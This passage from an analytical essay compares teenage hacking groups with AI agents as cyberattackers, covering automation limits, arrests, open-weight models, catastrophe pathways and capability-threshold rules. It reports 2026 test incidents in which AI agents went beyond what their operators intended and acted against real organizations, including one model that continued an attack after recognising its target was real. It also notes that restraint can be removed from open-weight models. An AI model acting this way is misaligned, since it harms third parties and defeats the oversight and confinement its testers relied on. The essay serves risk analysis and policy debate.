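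Getting phone numbers, bribing people and laundering money are harder to automate. Mythos 5 never got its phone number. Lapsus$ needed shop workers to carry out SIM swaps, and extortionists need a way to turn a ransom into money they can spend. An agent's operator can do these jobs or pay others to do them, as Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters offered to pay callers. But each helper is another person who might talk to the police. Payments also leave records, and investigators got a lead to Jubair from gift vouchers spent on a takeaway.

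These errands matter less to someone who wants to destroy data instead of selling it, because there is no ransom to launder.

### What agents have that the teenagers lacked

The table compares the two in the respects that affected these cases most.

| | Young hackers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Up to 16 hours at a time at Transport for London | Continuous, as long as someone pays for the computing |
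| Learning the trade | Often years of practice | A new copy starts with the same abilities |
| Languages | Those that members happened to speak | Many |
| Motives | Money, status and amusement | The task, though some agents have gone far beyond what their operators intended |
| Fear of prison | Apparently weak in several cases | None, though training can make a model refuse or stop |
| Phone numbers, bribes and cash | Their own contacts, or hired help | Usually a person has to arrange them |

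The Hugging Face intruders averaged about 163 actions an hour, day and night. Stamina also affects the quality of work, because tired people overlook things. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), which is about using agents for defence, says one of their advantages is that they can apply the same scrutiny to one task after another. That ability would be just as useful to an attacker reading through hundreds of stolen files.

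Many of these hackers had the advantage of being native English speakers. An agent that speaks many languages could reduce that advantage. It could also call companies whose employees speak languages that the young groups didn't know well enough to deceive them.

ITWeb reports on research by the BBC's Joe Tidy, who thinks a desire for chaos and infamy drives teenage hackers as much as money does. This desire sometimes hurt them badly, as when Lapsus$ boasted too soon about breaching Microsoft. An agent has no reputation to build, although AISI's agent left public messages for other reasons.

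An agent can't go to prison either, but training may restrain it in other ways. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. The older Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then concluded again that everything was a simulation. Anthropic cautions that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also try to remove this restraint.

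### Arresting the operator

Arrests probably ended Lapsus$, and they may have badly damaged Scattered Spider. These groups depended on a few people who had learned to talk their way past a help desk or navigate a network. When police arrested one of them, the group lost that person's skill as well as their labour.

An agent's technical skill is in its model, which other people can still use after police arrest the person who gave the agent its goal and seize the computer it ran on. Mirai is the closest precedent, because its code stayed in use long after its authors' involvement ended.

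Arresting an operator is still worthwhile because it removes the person who chooses the targets and handles the money, and it may deter others. Most agents stop when nobody pays for their computing, or when the owner of a rented server switches it off. Until then, an agent that can work unattended may continue after its operator is in custody.

Seizing criminals' computers has had mixed results. Operation Endgame, a multinational police campaign, disrupted the Bumblebee malware in May 2024, but it was back by October. SystemBC, another criminal service, returned within three months and DanaBot within six, according to Uren, who compares the work to mowing a lawn. The disruptions still delayed criminals, who had to rebuild their attacks around other tools. An open-weight model would be easier to replace, since its user could download the same one again.

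In the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026, the agents were taking tests set by researchers, so there was no criminal operator to arrest.

### What stronger models change

By late 2026, the strongest models were more technically skilled than most of these offenders, judging by AISI's tests and the Hugging Face break-in. Whether an attacker with limited skill can succeed is therefore no longer the relevant question for these models.

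The amateur record suggests a minimum for what AI agents could do. If teenagers with purchased passwords could take over a large company's network, a more skilled and equally persistent agent should be able to do at least as much of the technical work. The minimum is less certain for the parts of an attack that depended on phone calls, bribes and cash.

Persistence now matters most with cheap, open-weight or restricted models. A cheap model may need many attempts at a task that a stronger model could complete in a few. A restricted model may refuse until the user finds the right wording, so the user's persistence may matter more than the model's.

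Schneier thinks smaller open-source models, especially when used in groups, are already as good as the leading companies' models. AISI estimates instead that open models lag by four to seven months. If that lag holds, open models will match the strongest models of December 2026 sometime between April and July 2027. The argument about below-expert agents would then apply mainly to attackers who cannot afford to run the largest open models.

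### From a costly breach to a catastrophe

The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime discusses AI and cybercrime under the heading "Minimal skill, maximum harm". The cases support "minimal skill" better than "maximum harm". The attackers caused losses of hundreds of millions of pounds, deleted vaccination records in Brazil and attacked two American hospital groups in ways that could have endangered patients, but none of the cases caused mass death.

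A cyberattack that killed large numbers of people would probably need several things that these attacks lacked.

| Further step | What the cases contain |
|---|---|
| Control of equipment that runs a physical process, such as a power or water supply | Mostly office networks, customer databases and cloud accounts |
| Knowledge of how to make that process dangerous | Theft, locking and deletion of data |
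| A way past safety systems and staff who can take over by hand | Nothing comparable; London's trains and buses kept running |
| Failures at many sites together, or one that lasts | Some suppliers' breaches exposed many customers' data, but services eventually recovered |

*SoK* (2026), a review of AI and critical infrastructure, finds that some AI-assisted techniques for attacking office computers may also work on industrial systems. To use them effectively, an attacker would still have to understand the control protocols, the physical process, its safety limits and the engineering of the particular site. An agent could read manuals and stolen engineering documents much faster than a person. The young groups are not known to have tried this, so their record does not show how much it would help an attacker.

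Persistence also helps less when an attacker needs many successes at once. Suppose an attack has an independent 10 per cent chance of working at each of 50 power stations. The chance that at least one attack works is over 99 per cent, but the chance that 20 or more work together is only about 1 in 40 million. If all 50 stations rely on the same supplier, and there is a 10 per cent chance that one flaw opens every site, the chance of 20 or more failing together is also 10 per cent. In the PowerSchool and Salesloft Drift thefts, breaching one supplier exposed many of its customers, though the thieves took only data.

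An attacker could instead break into the sites one by one and wait until enough of them were ready. That would mean keeping access for months without anyone noticing, which spies do but the young groups rarely tried.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that these hackers could not have caused one. Most of them wanted money or attention, and there is no sign that any of them attempted mass murder. The judge found that even the Transport for London hackers had not intended the worst consequences prosecutors described. The cases therefore don't show what someone with the same access who was more intent on killing would have achieved.

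People who study the question disagree about the danger. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* cites experts who thought several factors were limiting catastrophic harm for the time being. It was published after Anthropic's August 2025 report on criminal misuse, but before agents had completed AISI's practice networks. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested AI models' hacking ability, discussed with ChinaTalk why a "cyber Pearl Harbor", predicted since the early 2000s, had never happened. He thinks AI has favoured defenders so far, but expects states to turn open-weight models into powerful weapons.

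*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that autonomous cyber weapons create a credible path to catastrophe. The paper is about weapons that militaries would build, so the record of amateurs neither supports nor undermines its argument.

A disaster might also happen without anyone intending it. Daniel Kaye knocked Deutsche Telekom's routers offline by mistake, and the agents in the 2026 tests reached organizations that nobody had meant to attack. IST placed those tests at Level 2 on its scale of warning signs for loss of control, which runs to Level 5. To cause a disaster, an accident would still have to reach equipment that people's lives depend on.

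### Rules that begin at expert skill

AI companies' safety policies often work by capability thresholds. When a test shows that a model has reached a certain dangerous ability, the company has to add protections. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, criticize this approach because it measures what a model can do and not how much harm to expect. They model harm with four factors, which in the simplest case multiply:

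expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 experts each make ten attempts a year, succeed 20 per cent of the time and cause $5 million of damage per success. Suppose also that 1,000 novices with AI agents each make 100 attempts a year, succeed 1 per cent of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. Each group's expected harm is $1 billion a year, so a rule that stopped only the experts would prevent half of the total.

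The researchers applied their method to nine kinds of attack and found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. AI increased both the number and the quality of attacks. These results are tentative because human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios. To produce estimates at scale, the team used language models as simulated experts, and it advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

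Schneier believes that most of today's AI systems, not only the leading ones, can already carry out attacks automatically. If he is right, lowering the threshold to cover modest hacking skill could bring almost every general-purpose model under the rule, including those that programmers use to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Rules can also depend on more than skill. Keep the Future Human, which proposes stopping short of AI that surpasses people, looks at autonomy, generality and intelligence together. It treats systems that lack at least one of these as tools that people can probably control. A general-purpose agent that works alone but falls short of expert ability would be in that group, though the proposal would still require independent safety audits before anyone released it. For hacking, the cost of running an agent and whether anyone can cut it off also matter, because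 they determine how many attempts an attacker can make.

A threshold at expert skill is still useful, because expert agents could get past defences that stop weaker ones and might do more damage each time. Ordinary precautions stopped the firewall attacker at better-protected organizations, so potential victims can themselves reduce much of the danger from less skilled agents. Uren wants governments to concentrate on such precautions, and calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

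Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build attacking agents, confine them to audited practice networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to assume that the confinement will hold, because AISI and Anthropic were both running controlled tests when their agents began acting against real people and organizations.
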